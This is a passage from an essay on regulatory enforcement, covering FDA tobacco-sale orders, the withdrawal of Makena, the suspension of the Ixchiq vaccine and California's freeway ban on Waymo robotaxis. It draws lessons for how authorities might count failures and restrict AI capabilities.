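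The law defines repeated violations as at least five within 36 months at one shop. FDA's *Determination of the Period Covered by a No-Tobacco-Sale Order* (2023) explains that a violation counts only if the shop has broken the same requirement before. A shop's first illegal sale therefore doesn't count, and neither does its first failure to check identification. But one sale can break both requirements, so a single inspection can add two to the count.

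The table follows the count of violations in *Go-Mart, Inc. d/b/a Go Mart 35* (2020), a West Virginia case decided by an administrative judge at the federal health department's Departmental Appeals Board.

| Inspection | Sale to a minor | Failure to check age | Repeated violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2014 | First breach | First breach | 0 |
| 7 December 2015 | Repeat | Repeat | 2 |
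| 10 August 2016 | Repeat | Repeat | 4 |
| 18 November 2017 | Repeat | Repeat | 6 |
| 12 August 2018 | Repeat | Not alleged | 7 |

At the last inspection, the cashier asked for the buyer's driving licence, which was clearly marked as belonging to a minor. The cashier then typed a random birth date into the till, which put the 16-year-old buyer's age at 31. All seven repeated violations fell within 36 months. The 2014 violations fell outside that period, but the later ones still counted as repeats because of them.

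A new shop that breaks both requirements every time therefore passes five violations at its fourth failed inspection. If it breaks only one requirement each time, it reaches five at the sixth. California's medical board would probably count a single bad sale only once. The FDA partly offsets its double counting by leaving out the first breach of each requirement.

The orders get longer each time:

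| Order | Longest period the FDA normally seeks |
|---|---|
| First | 30 days |
| Second | 6 months |
| Third or later | Permanent |

These limits come from guidance that doesn't bind the agency or the judge. Go-Mart had already agreed to one order, so after the 2018 sale the FDA asked for a six-month order, and the judge imposed three months. A single new sale was enough for the second order because old violations count until they are more than 36 months old, even if the retailer has completed an order for them.

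After a specified time, a shop under a permanent order can ask the FDA to change or end it. The agency must then consider whether the shop has taken effective steps against illegal sales, such as adopting and enforcing a written policy, explaining the law to staff, requiring them to check ages and disciplining those who break the law. This is a clearer exit test than 90 days of monitoring. However, a shop can do much of this on paper while its cashiers keep selling to teenagers, so the FDA also needs to send in more underage buyers.

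### Tang and Cheng's petrol station

The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Tang and Cheng, LLC d/b/a Arco* (2025) concerned a petrol station in Issaquah, Washington. The FDA counted violations from inspections on 5 January 2022, 4 October 2022 and 25 October 2023. At the last of these, an inspector watched the cashier sell a packet of Marlboros to an 18-year-old without asking for identification. The station also had violations from 2014 and 2015.

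The company admitted the 2023 sale and had settled the earlier cases on terms that stopped it from contesting them later. Both sides waived a hearing, but the judge still checked the FDA's evidence. She found five repeated violations and accepted that they justified an order. The only real dispute was over the 30 days the FDA wanted.

The decision does not list the five violations, and two breaches at each of three inspections would make six. The difference may come from Congress raising the minimum age from 18 to 21 in 2019. If the sale in January 2022 was the station's first breach of the new age limit, it would not count as a repeat, which would leave five. But a shop about to be barred from selling tobacco should not have to work this out, and the judge could have listed the violations in a short table.

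The FDA had to prove the violations, while the company had to prove any mitigating facts by a preponderance of the evidence. The company argued that tobacco made up about 24% of its sales and that a long ban would permanently drive away customers. It supplied no accounts, and the judge noted that it would keep the other 76% of its sales. It had stronger evidence that it had trained its staff, set its tills to require a date of birth and an identification scan, and started paying bonuses to employees who passed test purchases. The judge accepted that the company had made "extensive efforts" and cut the ban to 21 days.

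Some of these efforts came before the last illegal sale and failed to prevent it. In January 2023 the station joined We Card, a private programme that sends testers twice a month, and it reported a perfect score. It would have passed about 20 visits by October, when it failed the FDA's inspection. Twenty clean visits are weak evidence, just as 20 clean meat samples were at Jarratt. The new tills may not be reliable either, since Go-Mart's cashier got past a similar safeguard by typing a false date.

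Reducing a ban for real but late repairs still seems reasonable, because it gives other shops a reason to make them. But the judge didn't explain why the reduction was nine days rather than three or fifteen. The rule sets when a shop becomes eligible for a ban and leaves the ban's length largely to discretion.

It is also slow. The judge issued her decision nearly 18 months after the final sale, even though the company admitted everything. The law entitles a shop to a hearing before the ban begins, so the station could keep selling tobacco until then. By contrast, FSIS stopped the liverwurst line within a day of the first positive test.

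### Whether a fixed count works

The FDA's rule has two big advantages over the discretion FSIS had. It is predictable, because a shop can work out from its own record how close it is to a ban. It is also hard to evade. Doctors can avoid a strike under Florida's three-incident rule by settling, but a shop that settles with the FDA admits the violations, which still count. The rule doesn't entirely prevent inaction, because the law allows the agency to seek an order after the fifth repeated violation but doesn't require it to.

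The main weakness is that the count ignores exposure, which for a tobacco shop is partly the number of inspections. If two shops already have old breaches of both requirements on record and break both each time they fail, each would exceed five repeated violations at its third failed inspection within 36 months, however many inspections it passed.

| Chance of failing each inspection | Inspections in 36 months | Chance of reaching five |
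|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | Under 1% |
| 10% | 20 | About 32% |
| 50% | 4 | About 31% |

A shop that fails one inspection in ten is as likely to face a ban as one that fails half, if the FDA inspects the first shop five times as often. A statistical test of the kind that could have detected Shipman would account for the number of inspections, though shopkeepers would find it harder to understand than a count.

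The count also doesn't reflect severity. A sale to a customer who turns 21 next week counts as much as a sale to a 12-year-old. This matters less for tobacco than it would for food, because most illegal tobacco sales do broadly similar harm. At a meat plant, peeling caulk and water dripping onto exposed meat are both violations, but the second is far more dangerous.

A limit of five would therefore have been unworkable for meat plants. At the national rate, an average plant gets its fifth violation after about 430 checks. Even if only repeats counted, FSIS would probably have to consider closing many large plants that pose little danger. A much higher limit might spare a small plant with a few very serious violations.

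Counting each shop separately can also hide a problem with the company that owns it. A chain of 100 shops could have 400 repeated violations, four at each shop, without facing a single order. FSIS looked more widely after the outbreak and assessed Boar's Head plants in four states. Inspectors had recorded unsanitary conditions at several of them (Aleccia, 2025, *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and 'general filth' at Boar's Head plants*). A fault that appears at several sites probably has a common cause in how the company is run.

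### AI failures of both kinds

Some AI failures resemble underage tobacco sales. They are separate events, an outsider can test for them, and it is usually clear whether they happened. Others resemble the faults in a dirty food plant. Each may be harmless on most days, but together they make a disaster more likely.

| Like an underage sale | Like a dirty plant |
|---|---|
| A chatbot sends sexual material to an account registered to a 13-year-old | Staff regularly skip safety tests before releasing updates |
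| A voice-cloning tool copies someone who has not consented | Nobody reads the alerts about misuse |
| A shopping agent spends more than its user's limit | Too many employees can switch off the safeguards |

A fixed count could work for failures like those in the first column if the rule also set the number of attempts, such as five failures in 1,000. The FDA's underage buyers can make only a limited number of visits, but an authority could test a chatbot 10,000 times in an afternoon and find five failures in almost any product. The testers should use ordinary accounts so that the developer can't recognise them and treat them differently. An authority should also count a developer's failures across all products that use the same model, or the developer could spread one fault over several apps and stay under the limit in each.

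Assessing weaknesses like those in the second column takes inspectors with access to the company and the expertise to judge which faults are dangerous. A count can still force them to decide, as a deadline for serious findings could have done at Silicon Valley Bank. For example, a rule could require the authority to restrict the capability, or publish its reasons for not doing so, if the same serious weakness came back three times in a year.

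## Drugs: the withdrawal of Makena and the suspension of Ixchiq

The FDA also regulates medicines, but it rarely does so by counting violations. A company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can withdraw its approval if the evidence no longer supports the drug. Withdrawal can take years. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for four years after a large trial found no benefit. The agency moved much faster with Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. It suspended the vaccine's licence 16 days after approving a new label.

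### Who has to prove what

Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), the US health secretary must withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and the chance of a hearing, on any of these findings:

- tests or experience show that the drug is unsafe;
- new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe";
- new information, taken together with the old, leaves a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works;
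- the company's application contained an untrue statement of material fact, or the company did not file patent information in time.

Because the standard is "not shown to be safe", a drug can lose its approval when the evidence about it is evenly balanced, even though nobody has proved it unsafe. The FDA's rule for formal hearings, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof*, similarly puts the burden of proof on whoever contests the withdrawal, the reverse of the usual rule for revoking a licence.

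The Act also allows withdrawal for poor manufacturing or a misleading label, but only if the company doesn't correct the fault within a reasonable time after written notice. It gives no such period for a drug that is unsafe or doesn't work, presumably because the company can't change the molecule. An AI developer can usually change its product, so in this respect a faulty AI capability is more like a manufacturing fault than an unsafe drug.

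Vaccines and other biological products have their own rules for revoking licences. *Revocation of license*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists the grounds, which include refusing entry to inspectors and selling a product that is "not safe and effective for all of its intended uses". As with other federal licences, the manufacturer normally gets a chance to comply first, unless it broke the rules wilfully or the FDA suspends the licence because of a danger to health.

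It is easier to suspend a vaccine than a drug:

| | Withdrawing a drug | Suspending a drug | Suspending a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government needs | A finding such as "not shown to be safe" | A finding of imminent hazard to public health | Reasonable grounds to believe that a ground for revocation exists and endangers health |
| Who decides | Normally the FDA | The health secretary, who cannot delegate the decision | The FDA's commissioner or the head of its biologics centre |
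| When the company gets a hearing | Before the withdrawal | Soon after the suspension | After the suspension, if the FDA moves to revoke |

A rule change by the FDA (1999) gave the head of the biologics centre the power to issue these suspensions. After a suspension, the agency must either start revocation proceedings or, if the manufacturer agrees, put them on hold while the two sides try to resolve the problem, according to FindLaw's *Suspension of license*. The regulation sets no deadline for either. This gap matters because the Supreme Court ruled for the horse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* on the ground that New York had set no deadline for his hearing.

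### Makena's provisional approval

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw the approval through a quicker procedure if that trial fails.

The FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in February 2011. Babies born before 37 weeks of pregnancy are more likely to die or become seriously ill, and the FDA had approved no other drug to prevent early birth. The evidence came from a trial led by Paul Meis at 19 American university clinics. It enrolled 463 women who had previously had a premature baby and gave them weekly injections of either Makena's active ingredient or a placebo. Of the women on the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on the placebo.

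The placebo figure was much higher than the 37% the researchers had expected, so the women on the drug did only as well as untreated women had been expected to do. Outside advisers questioned this in 2006, according to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). They also voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for harm to the baby. The agency changed its mind on that point after new research found that babies born only a few weeks early also had worse health.

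### The PROLONG trial

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, ran from 2009 to 2018 in nine countries and enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the Meis trial. Its entry criteria were almost the same, and neither the women nor their doctors knew who was receiving the drug. PROLONG also directly measured whether babies died or had any of several serious complications.

| Outcome | Meis, drug | Meis, placebo | PROLONG, drug | PROLONG, placebo |
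|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

None of the differences in PROLONG was statistically significant. In the Meis trial, the drug had cut births before 37 weeks by about a third. PROLONG's results were compatible with anything from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase in these births, so they ruled out an effect as large as the one in the Meis trial but not a small benefit.

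The provisional approval also made the confirmatory trial harder to run. Once American women could get Makena from a doctor, few wanted to risk receiving a placebo, and most of PROLONG's American participants had joined before the approval. The trial had to recruit abroad, and 61% of its participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The company later argued that, because of this, the result didn't apply to Americans.

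### Four years from result to removal

The final decision came on 6 April 2023, more than twelve years after the approval.

| Stage | End date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to PROLONG's results | 8 March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| Results to advisory committee's vote | 29 October 2019 | 8 months |
| Vote to proposal to withdraw | 5 October 2020 | 11 months |
| Proposal to agreement to hold a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 10 months |
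| Agreement to start of hearing | 17 October 2022 | 14 months |
| Start of hearing to decision | 6 April 2023 | Nearly 6 months |

The company caused little of this delay directly. It took nine of the 15 days it had to request a hearing, and the FDA then took ten months to agree to one. Celia Witten, the deputy head of the biologics centre, presided. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes a further year of disputes over documents, drafting questions and choosing committee members.

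The 19 months before the proposal are harder to excuse than the 30 months after it, because hearing rules weren't yet slowing the agency. In October 2019 its advisers voted unanimously that PROLONG did not confirm a benefit, and 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that Makena worked. The pandemic may explain some of the delay in 2020. Many doctors didn't wait for the agency, and the company reported that use of the treatment fell by 45% after PROLONG's publication.

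### The case for keeping Makena

Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to babies but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk. The much lower rate of early births in PROLONG's placebo group partly supports this argument. However, the FDA's analyses did not find that the drug worked better for high-risk women in either trial.

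Covis proposed narrowing the approval to a high-risk group while it ran another trial. It based this on 87 of PROLONG's participants, about 5%, and conceded that the analysis only suggested a hypothesis. The agency had a stronger objection to an earlier analysis, which selected women partly by how often women on the placebo at the same clinic gave birth early. Even if a drug does nothing, some clinics will by chance have more early births in the placebo group, and selecting those clinics makes the drug look effective. An AI developer could mislead an authority in the same way by choosing, after seeing the results, the group of users for whom a capability seemed to work best.

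Some patients testified that Makena had helped them. Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that evidence from American women of colour should count for more than a failed trial in mostly white European women. Premature birth is especially common among Black Americans, but only 113 of PROLONG's American participants were Black. If a third of them received the placebo and about 30% gave birth early, the measured effect could be wrong by 18 percentage points either way, as large as the whole effect in the Meis trial. Berhane was right that PROLONG couldn't show whether Makena worked for Black American women. But the Meis trial had not found a larger benefit for Black women, so there was no good evidence that they would respond differently.

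Covis also warned that if the FDA withdrew Makena, pharmacies would mix their own, less closely regulated versions. It claimed that a new trial would be easier to run with Makena on the market. PROLONG's trouble recruiting Americans suggests otherwise, and the committee's patient representative said she would have found a way to get the drug instead of joining a trial.

The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. Thirteen members voted that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented early birth, one voted that it did, and one abstained because nobody could say that the drug was ineffective either. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician and one of the 13, thought the evidence was back to "square zero".

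The agency was able to withdraw Makena because Covis still had to show that the drug worked. Makena would probably have stayed on the market if the agency had needed to prove that it was ineffective. The drug's known side effects, which include blood clots, depression and allergic reactions (Fortune, 2023), weren't new or especially common. They were enough to justify removal only because nobody had established that the drug had a benefit.

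Covis eventually offered to withdraw the drug after a wind-down period. The FDA's drug centre refused, because a formal order would be more certain and would remove the generic versions at the same time, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*. The final decision took effect immediately. Fortune notes that the agency had never before forced a company to remove a drug approved on promising early data, because other companies had agreed to withdraw theirs first. The only earlier hearing of this kind concerned the cancer drug Avastin, which lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011 but kept it for other cancers. Removing one capability from an AI system and leaving the rest would be similar.

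### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022, too late to affect Makena, because the new rules did not apply to withdrawals already under way. Under the old law, in the U.S. Code (2013), a company could demand an "informal hearing". Makena's took two years to arrange. The new version, in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, replaces it with:

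- notice and an explanation of the proposed withdrawal;
- a meeting with the commissioner or a representative;
- a written appeal to the commissioner or to a senior official who had no part in the proposal;
- a period for public comment, with a published reply.

The company can still ask for an advisory committee, but only if none has already advised on the withdrawal. The 2019 committee on Makena might have made a second one in 2022 unnecessary.

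The reform also requires the FDA to set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval without waiting for a result. The agency can also require the trial to start before approval, though this wouldn't have helped much with Makena, because PROLONG started before the approval, in 2009, and still took another seven years after it.

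Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, was an early test of the new procedure. Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* mentions that its maker appealed under that procedure. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, less than eight months later, compared with 30 months for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States. The new law sets no deadline for the agency, so a withdrawal could still be slow.

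### Provisional permission for AI

A legislature could create a similar provisional permission for risky AI capabilities. The developer would have to prove by a fixed date that the capability was safe in real use, and would lose the permission if the evidence was inconclusive. This would matter most for rare failures, where an authority might wait years for enough evidence to prove that a developer is incapable.

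I expect that whether permission continues or expires by default will matter more than the hearing procedure. Makena's approval continued until the FDA acted, so every month of delay favoured the company. If an AI developer's permission expired automatically, delay would count against the developer, giving it a strong reason to finish its tests. Some useful capabilities would lapse because a study ran late, so the authority should be able to grant an extension if it published its reasons.

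The authority should also get the comparison it needs before a general release. For example, if it wants to know whether an AI tutor's safeguards protect children, the developer could first offer the tutor to some schools chosen at random. Once every child can use the tutor at home, there may be no suitable comparison group left.

### Ixchiq's suspension

Ixchiq also had accelerated approval, which the FDA granted in 2023. It contains live, weakened chikungunya virus. Its French maker, Valneva, had not yet confirmed in further studies that it prevented disease.

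On 9 May 2025 the FDA recommended that people aged 60 and over stop receiving Ixchiq while it investigated reports of serious illness, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. It lifted this pause on 6 August and approved a revised label. On 22 August it suspended the licence for everyone.

Four new reports of illness resembling chikungunya had arrived in the meantime. All came from outside the United States, and three involved people aged 70 or over, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *As Chikungunya Spreads Worldwide, FDA Halts Use of U.S.-Approved Vaccine Ixchiq* (2025). epocrates' *FDA suspends Ixchiq license over safety risks* (2025) links the vaccine to 21 hospitalisations and three deaths in total, as well as several neurological and heart complications. Most of the patients were older people with chronic conditions.

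The evidence that the vaccine was responsible was much stronger for one death than for the other cases. The patient died of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and a genetic test found the vaccine's strain of the virus in the spinal fluid. The other cases are harder to interpret because a live vaccine could plausibly cause a mild or severe version of the disease, but someone vaccinated during an outbreak might also have caught the wild virus.

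Valneva said it would investigate the new cases and remained committed to keeping the vaccine available as chikungunya spread. In July, before the FDA cited the four new reports, the European Medicines Agency had lifted its own temporary restriction on people aged 65 and over and advised giving the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant. In February 2026, the suspension was still the latest safety action on the FDA's product page, *IXCHIQ*.

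### Acting without a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate from the 21 hospitalisations requires the number of people vaccinated. The rate would be about one in 1,900 if 40,000 people received Ixchiq, but one in 19,000 if 400,000 did.

Even if regulators knew exactly how often the vaccine causes serious harm, their decision would still depend on the local risk from the disease. Suppose the vaccine puts one person in 1,900 in hospital and prevents chikungunya completely. For travellers whose risk of being hospitalised with the disease is one in 10,000, it does more harm than good. During an outbreak that would put one person in 100 in hospital, it prevents 19 hospitalisations for each one it causes. Two competent regulators could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence.

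I think the suspension was defensible. The FDA had good evidence that the vaccine could kill, and Valneva had not confirmed its benefit. Americans could also still get another chikungunya vaccine, Vimkunya. IDPH's *FDA Suspends Biologics License for IXCHIQ (Chikungunya Vaccine, Live)* (2025), a memo from the Illinois health department, confirms that the suspension did not affect Vimkunya. Under the earlier formula, this alternative made a wrongful suspension less harmful, so the agency needed less certainty to act.

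It is less clear why a restriction by age wouldn't have been enough, since the FDA had used one until 6 August. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a law firm's analysis, attributes the change partly to later reports of illness in relatively healthy people under 65. That would be a good reason to go beyond an age restriction, but three of the four new cases were in people aged 70 or over, so there was little evidence about younger people.

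An AI authority could act on one severe failure in the same way. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the patient dies, and the chatbot's log contains the message. The authority would know that the chatbot can make this error, but not whether it does so once in a thousand conversations or once in a hundred million. Suspending the chatbot's advice about doses for two weeks would do little harm if patients could ask a pharmacist, and the developer could use the time to test the chatbot on several hundred thousand similar questions.

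The conditions for lifting a suspension would also have to suit the fault. Under eCFR's *Licenses; reissuance*, the FDA may reinstate a suspended licence once the manufacturer shows that it complies with the requirements and passes any necessary inspection. That works well when the fault is a dirty factory, but Valneva can't remove the live virus from its vaccine. A chatbot's developer could probably fix the dosing error, so the authority could set a maximum error rate for the new version and test it before lifting the suspension.

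## Robotaxis: Waymo's loss of California freeways and Cruise's suspension

California has already taken one capability away from an AI developer whose repairs kept failing. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began offering driverless taxi rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from every California freeway because they kept driving into construction zones. They can still carry passengers on city streets. The DMV had been much harsher with Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, in October 2023, when it took away the company's permission to run any car in the state without a human driver after one serious crash and a dispute over what Cruise had told officials about it.

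### Three repairs in seven months

Most of the detail about Waymo's failures comes from the company. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and recall the vehicles. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. The timeline below combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, with details from a later filing, as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

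| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limits freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo limits freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its software, files a recall of 3,871 cars and starts returning to freeways |
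| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes at least eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo issues another update |
| A few days later | Three more cars enter lanes that crews have coned off |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

When Waymo first filed the June recall with NHTSA, it promised only unspecified improvements. In the amended version, it said the new software was better at recognising construction zones, slowed down when it detected a possible one, and no longer prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo also tried to keep its cars away from closures it knew about in advance. It told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first updates. Local press reported a return in late July, which may be when passengers could book freeway trips again.

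In the last three entries, three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, but sources disagree on the date. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts the entries in the previous week, which fits the recall filing better. If KQED is right, a third repair had failed within days.

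An authority could count these incidents as one repeated failure or as several, depending on how broadly it describes them. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to other hazards. An engineer could fairly call those two different bugs. The DMV looked at the result, and each time a car had ended up where construction crews were supposed to be safe from traffic. Judging by the result seems better, since a developer can nearly always find some technical difference between two failures. The fault also carried over to a newer product. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, the only one that could then drive on freeways by itself, but the autumn incidents involved the sixth generation too.

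In June, before the autumn failures, the driverless-car safety engineer Phil Koopman criticised Waymo's repairs in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He asked why the company's early fixes had not been recalls from the start, and how many other quick fixes the public had never heard about. The June recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and earlier ones covered flooded roads and stopped school buses. Austin's school district complained in late 2025 that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses illegally after a software fix. This second fault to come back after a fix, though it has little to do with freeway cones, suggests that Waymo's way of checking repairs may be weak in general.

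### The finding of an imminent hazard

The DMV's order of 11 November covers both of Waymo's permits for driverless cars, one for carrying the public and one for testing. The agency found that driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers hold back the vehicles behind them, often by weaving across the lanes. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

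The DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The order closely matches section 228.22 of those rules, in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. That section lets the agency restrict a permit when a full suspension isn't necessary. It can limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a person in the car. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard.

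The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur, or get worse, before an investigation can finish. So the DMV did not need to wait for an injury. But the definition does not quantify "substantial", and the agency published no estimate of the risk.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 11 times in about six weeks that autumn. If an investigation took three months and the cars kept doing so at the same rate, they would enter closed lanes about 24 more times.

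| Chance that one entry seriously injures someone | Chance of at least one such injury in three months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 21% |
| 1 in 20 | 71% |

Most people would call 21% a substantial chance of a severe injury, but whether 2% qualifies is less clear. Eleven entries without a serious injury are too few to show which row is right. Even if one entry in 20 caused a serious injury, there would be a 57% chance of seeing none in 11. The DMV's finding was therefore reasonable if the agency thought the risk per entry was around 1% or higher, which is plausible for a car travelling at speed near pedestrians. Wilkins recounts that one couple's robotaxi accelerated through a construction zone in May with police chasing it.

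### Why city streets stayed open

The incidents the DMV cited all happened on freeways, and its rules allow it to restrict a permit by road type. Waymo could still provide more than half a million trips a week, though some passengers would have longer journeys. Under the earlier formula, this made the decision easier, because wrongly restricting freeway driving would do far less damage than wrongly suspending the whole service.

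The DMV could have imposed an even narrower restriction, such as a ban on freeway driving at night, when crews close many lanes. But Waymo had already tried and failed to avoid planned closures, and the incident on Interstate 280 was unrelated to construction.

Some evidence suggests the trouble wasn't confined to freeways. Waymo's recalls of 19 November covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which mostly happens at ordinary intersections. A car that misreads an officer on a city street may well have the same weakness as one that tries to pass a patrol car on a freeway. Leaving the streets open was still defensible, because city speeds are lower and Waymo had reportedly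 already updated the software for this second fault.

The DMV's rules would have allowed a much harsher response to the recalls. The DMV can immediately suspend any vehicle with an open federal recall of its driving system, which in November could have meant the entire fleet. This rule punishes a company for admitting a defect and gives it a reason to describe a repair as a routine update, which is what Koopman suspected. It would be better to let the DMV act on the defect itself, whether or not the company has filed a recall.

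Waymo also had a right to a hearing, but a company has only five days to request one after an immediate restriction. If Waymo received the order on the day it took effect, that period ended on 16 November, the day before the restriction became public. The DMV must then hold the hearing within 21 days, before an official from its own staff, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The 21-day deadline makes California's procedure fairer than New York's was in *Barry v. Barchi*. Waymo has not publicly disputed the order. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets and says it is working with the DMV to resume them.

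### Whether a good overall record is an answer

Waymo's defence is that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit when its cars entered the closure on US 101. The company said the same about the closed-lane recall as a whole, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

Waymo's general safety record is also very good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter gives the company's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer.

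These figures are a strong reason to let Waymo keep driving on city streets, but they are weak evidence about freeway construction zones. They end in June, before the autumn incidents. Waymo offered no freeway rides until November 2025 and cut back its freeway driving twice in the spring, so most of the miles must have been on other roads. An average can also hide a serious weakness in one part of the service. In the invented figures below, people and robotaxis drive the same number of miles on each type of road.

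| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 90 | 6 | 93% fewer |
| Freeways | 10 | 12 | 20% more |
| All roads | 100 | 18 | 82% fewer |

There is no evidence that Waymo drives worse than people on freeways, but the 82% figure doesn't rule it out. Waymo could help its case by publishing separate freeway results.

A better argument for Waymo is that banning its cars from freeways could cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose that on the same freeway trips, human drivers would have ten injury crashes and robotaxis would have three, one of them in a construction zone. If all the passengers switched to human drivers, the ban would prevent three injury crashes and cause ten. The ban could increase crashes overall even if robotaxis were much worse than people at driving through construction zones.

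This argument should carry some weight, since an authority that ignored it could easily make the roads more dangerous. But many passengers will take a slower robotaxi on city streets, and others will drive or ride with a person for a few months while Waymo works on a fix, so the extra risk is temporary. The danger also falls on different people. A passenger chooses the robotaxi and benefits from its general safety, while a road worker gains nothing from the trip and relies on drivers to obey the cones. Authorities don't usually excuse a dangerous habit because the driver is otherwise careful. Illinois revoked Love's licence over his traffic offences without waiting for him to injure someone.

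A developer's good overall safety record is therefore relevant to how much permission an authority should take away, but it doesn't show that the developer can do the particular thing it keeps getting wrong.

### The missing number of construction zones

The DMV has described only in outline how often the cars failed, and neither it nor Waymo has said how many freeway closures the cars passed safely. The 11 entries in those six weeks would be a failure rate of about one in 90 if the cars met 1,000 closures, but about one in 9,000 if they met 100,000.

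A rough guess based on the number of trips falls between the two. Half a million trips a week is three million in six weeks. If one trip in ten used a freeway, and one in 20 of those passed a closed lane, the cars would have met 15,000 closures and entered about one in 1,400 of them. Both fractions are invented, but Waymo could calculate the real ones from its logs.

The number would also help to show whether the June repair worked. The filings describe 13 entries in April and May and at least 11 in October and November, which suggests that the repair did little unless the cars met many more closures in the autumn. If the service had grown so much that they met ten times as many, the failure rate fell by more than 90% and the repair worked well. Road crews would still be in about as much danger as before, so the DMV might have been right to act, but it could have limited the number of cars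 on freeways instead of banning them all.

Counting each car separately may also exaggerate the pattern. Three cars entering the same closure probably reflect one mistake, so a sequential test like the one for Shipman and Bristol should count them as one failure.

It would also need a standard for comparison. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and crashes in American work zones kill roughly 900 people a year. Nobody seems to have measured how often an ordinary driver passes through a line of cones by mistake. If it happens once in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars might be no worse than average. They should still be held to a higher standard in one respect, because a person frightened by this mistake will probably be more careful afterwards, while the whole fleet will keep making it until Waymo changes the software.

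California doesn't appear to collect the number routinely. Sections 228.34 to 228.40 of the DMV's rules require companies to report crashes, stranded cars, certain system failures and total miles, but not construction zones. For now, the DMV can ask Waymo for the figure when it reviews the repair.

### What Waymo has to show

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This requirement covers more than the original fault, which is sensible after the incident with the highway patrol. But the DMV has not given a timeline or said how many closures the cars must pass, how often they may fail or who will check the results.

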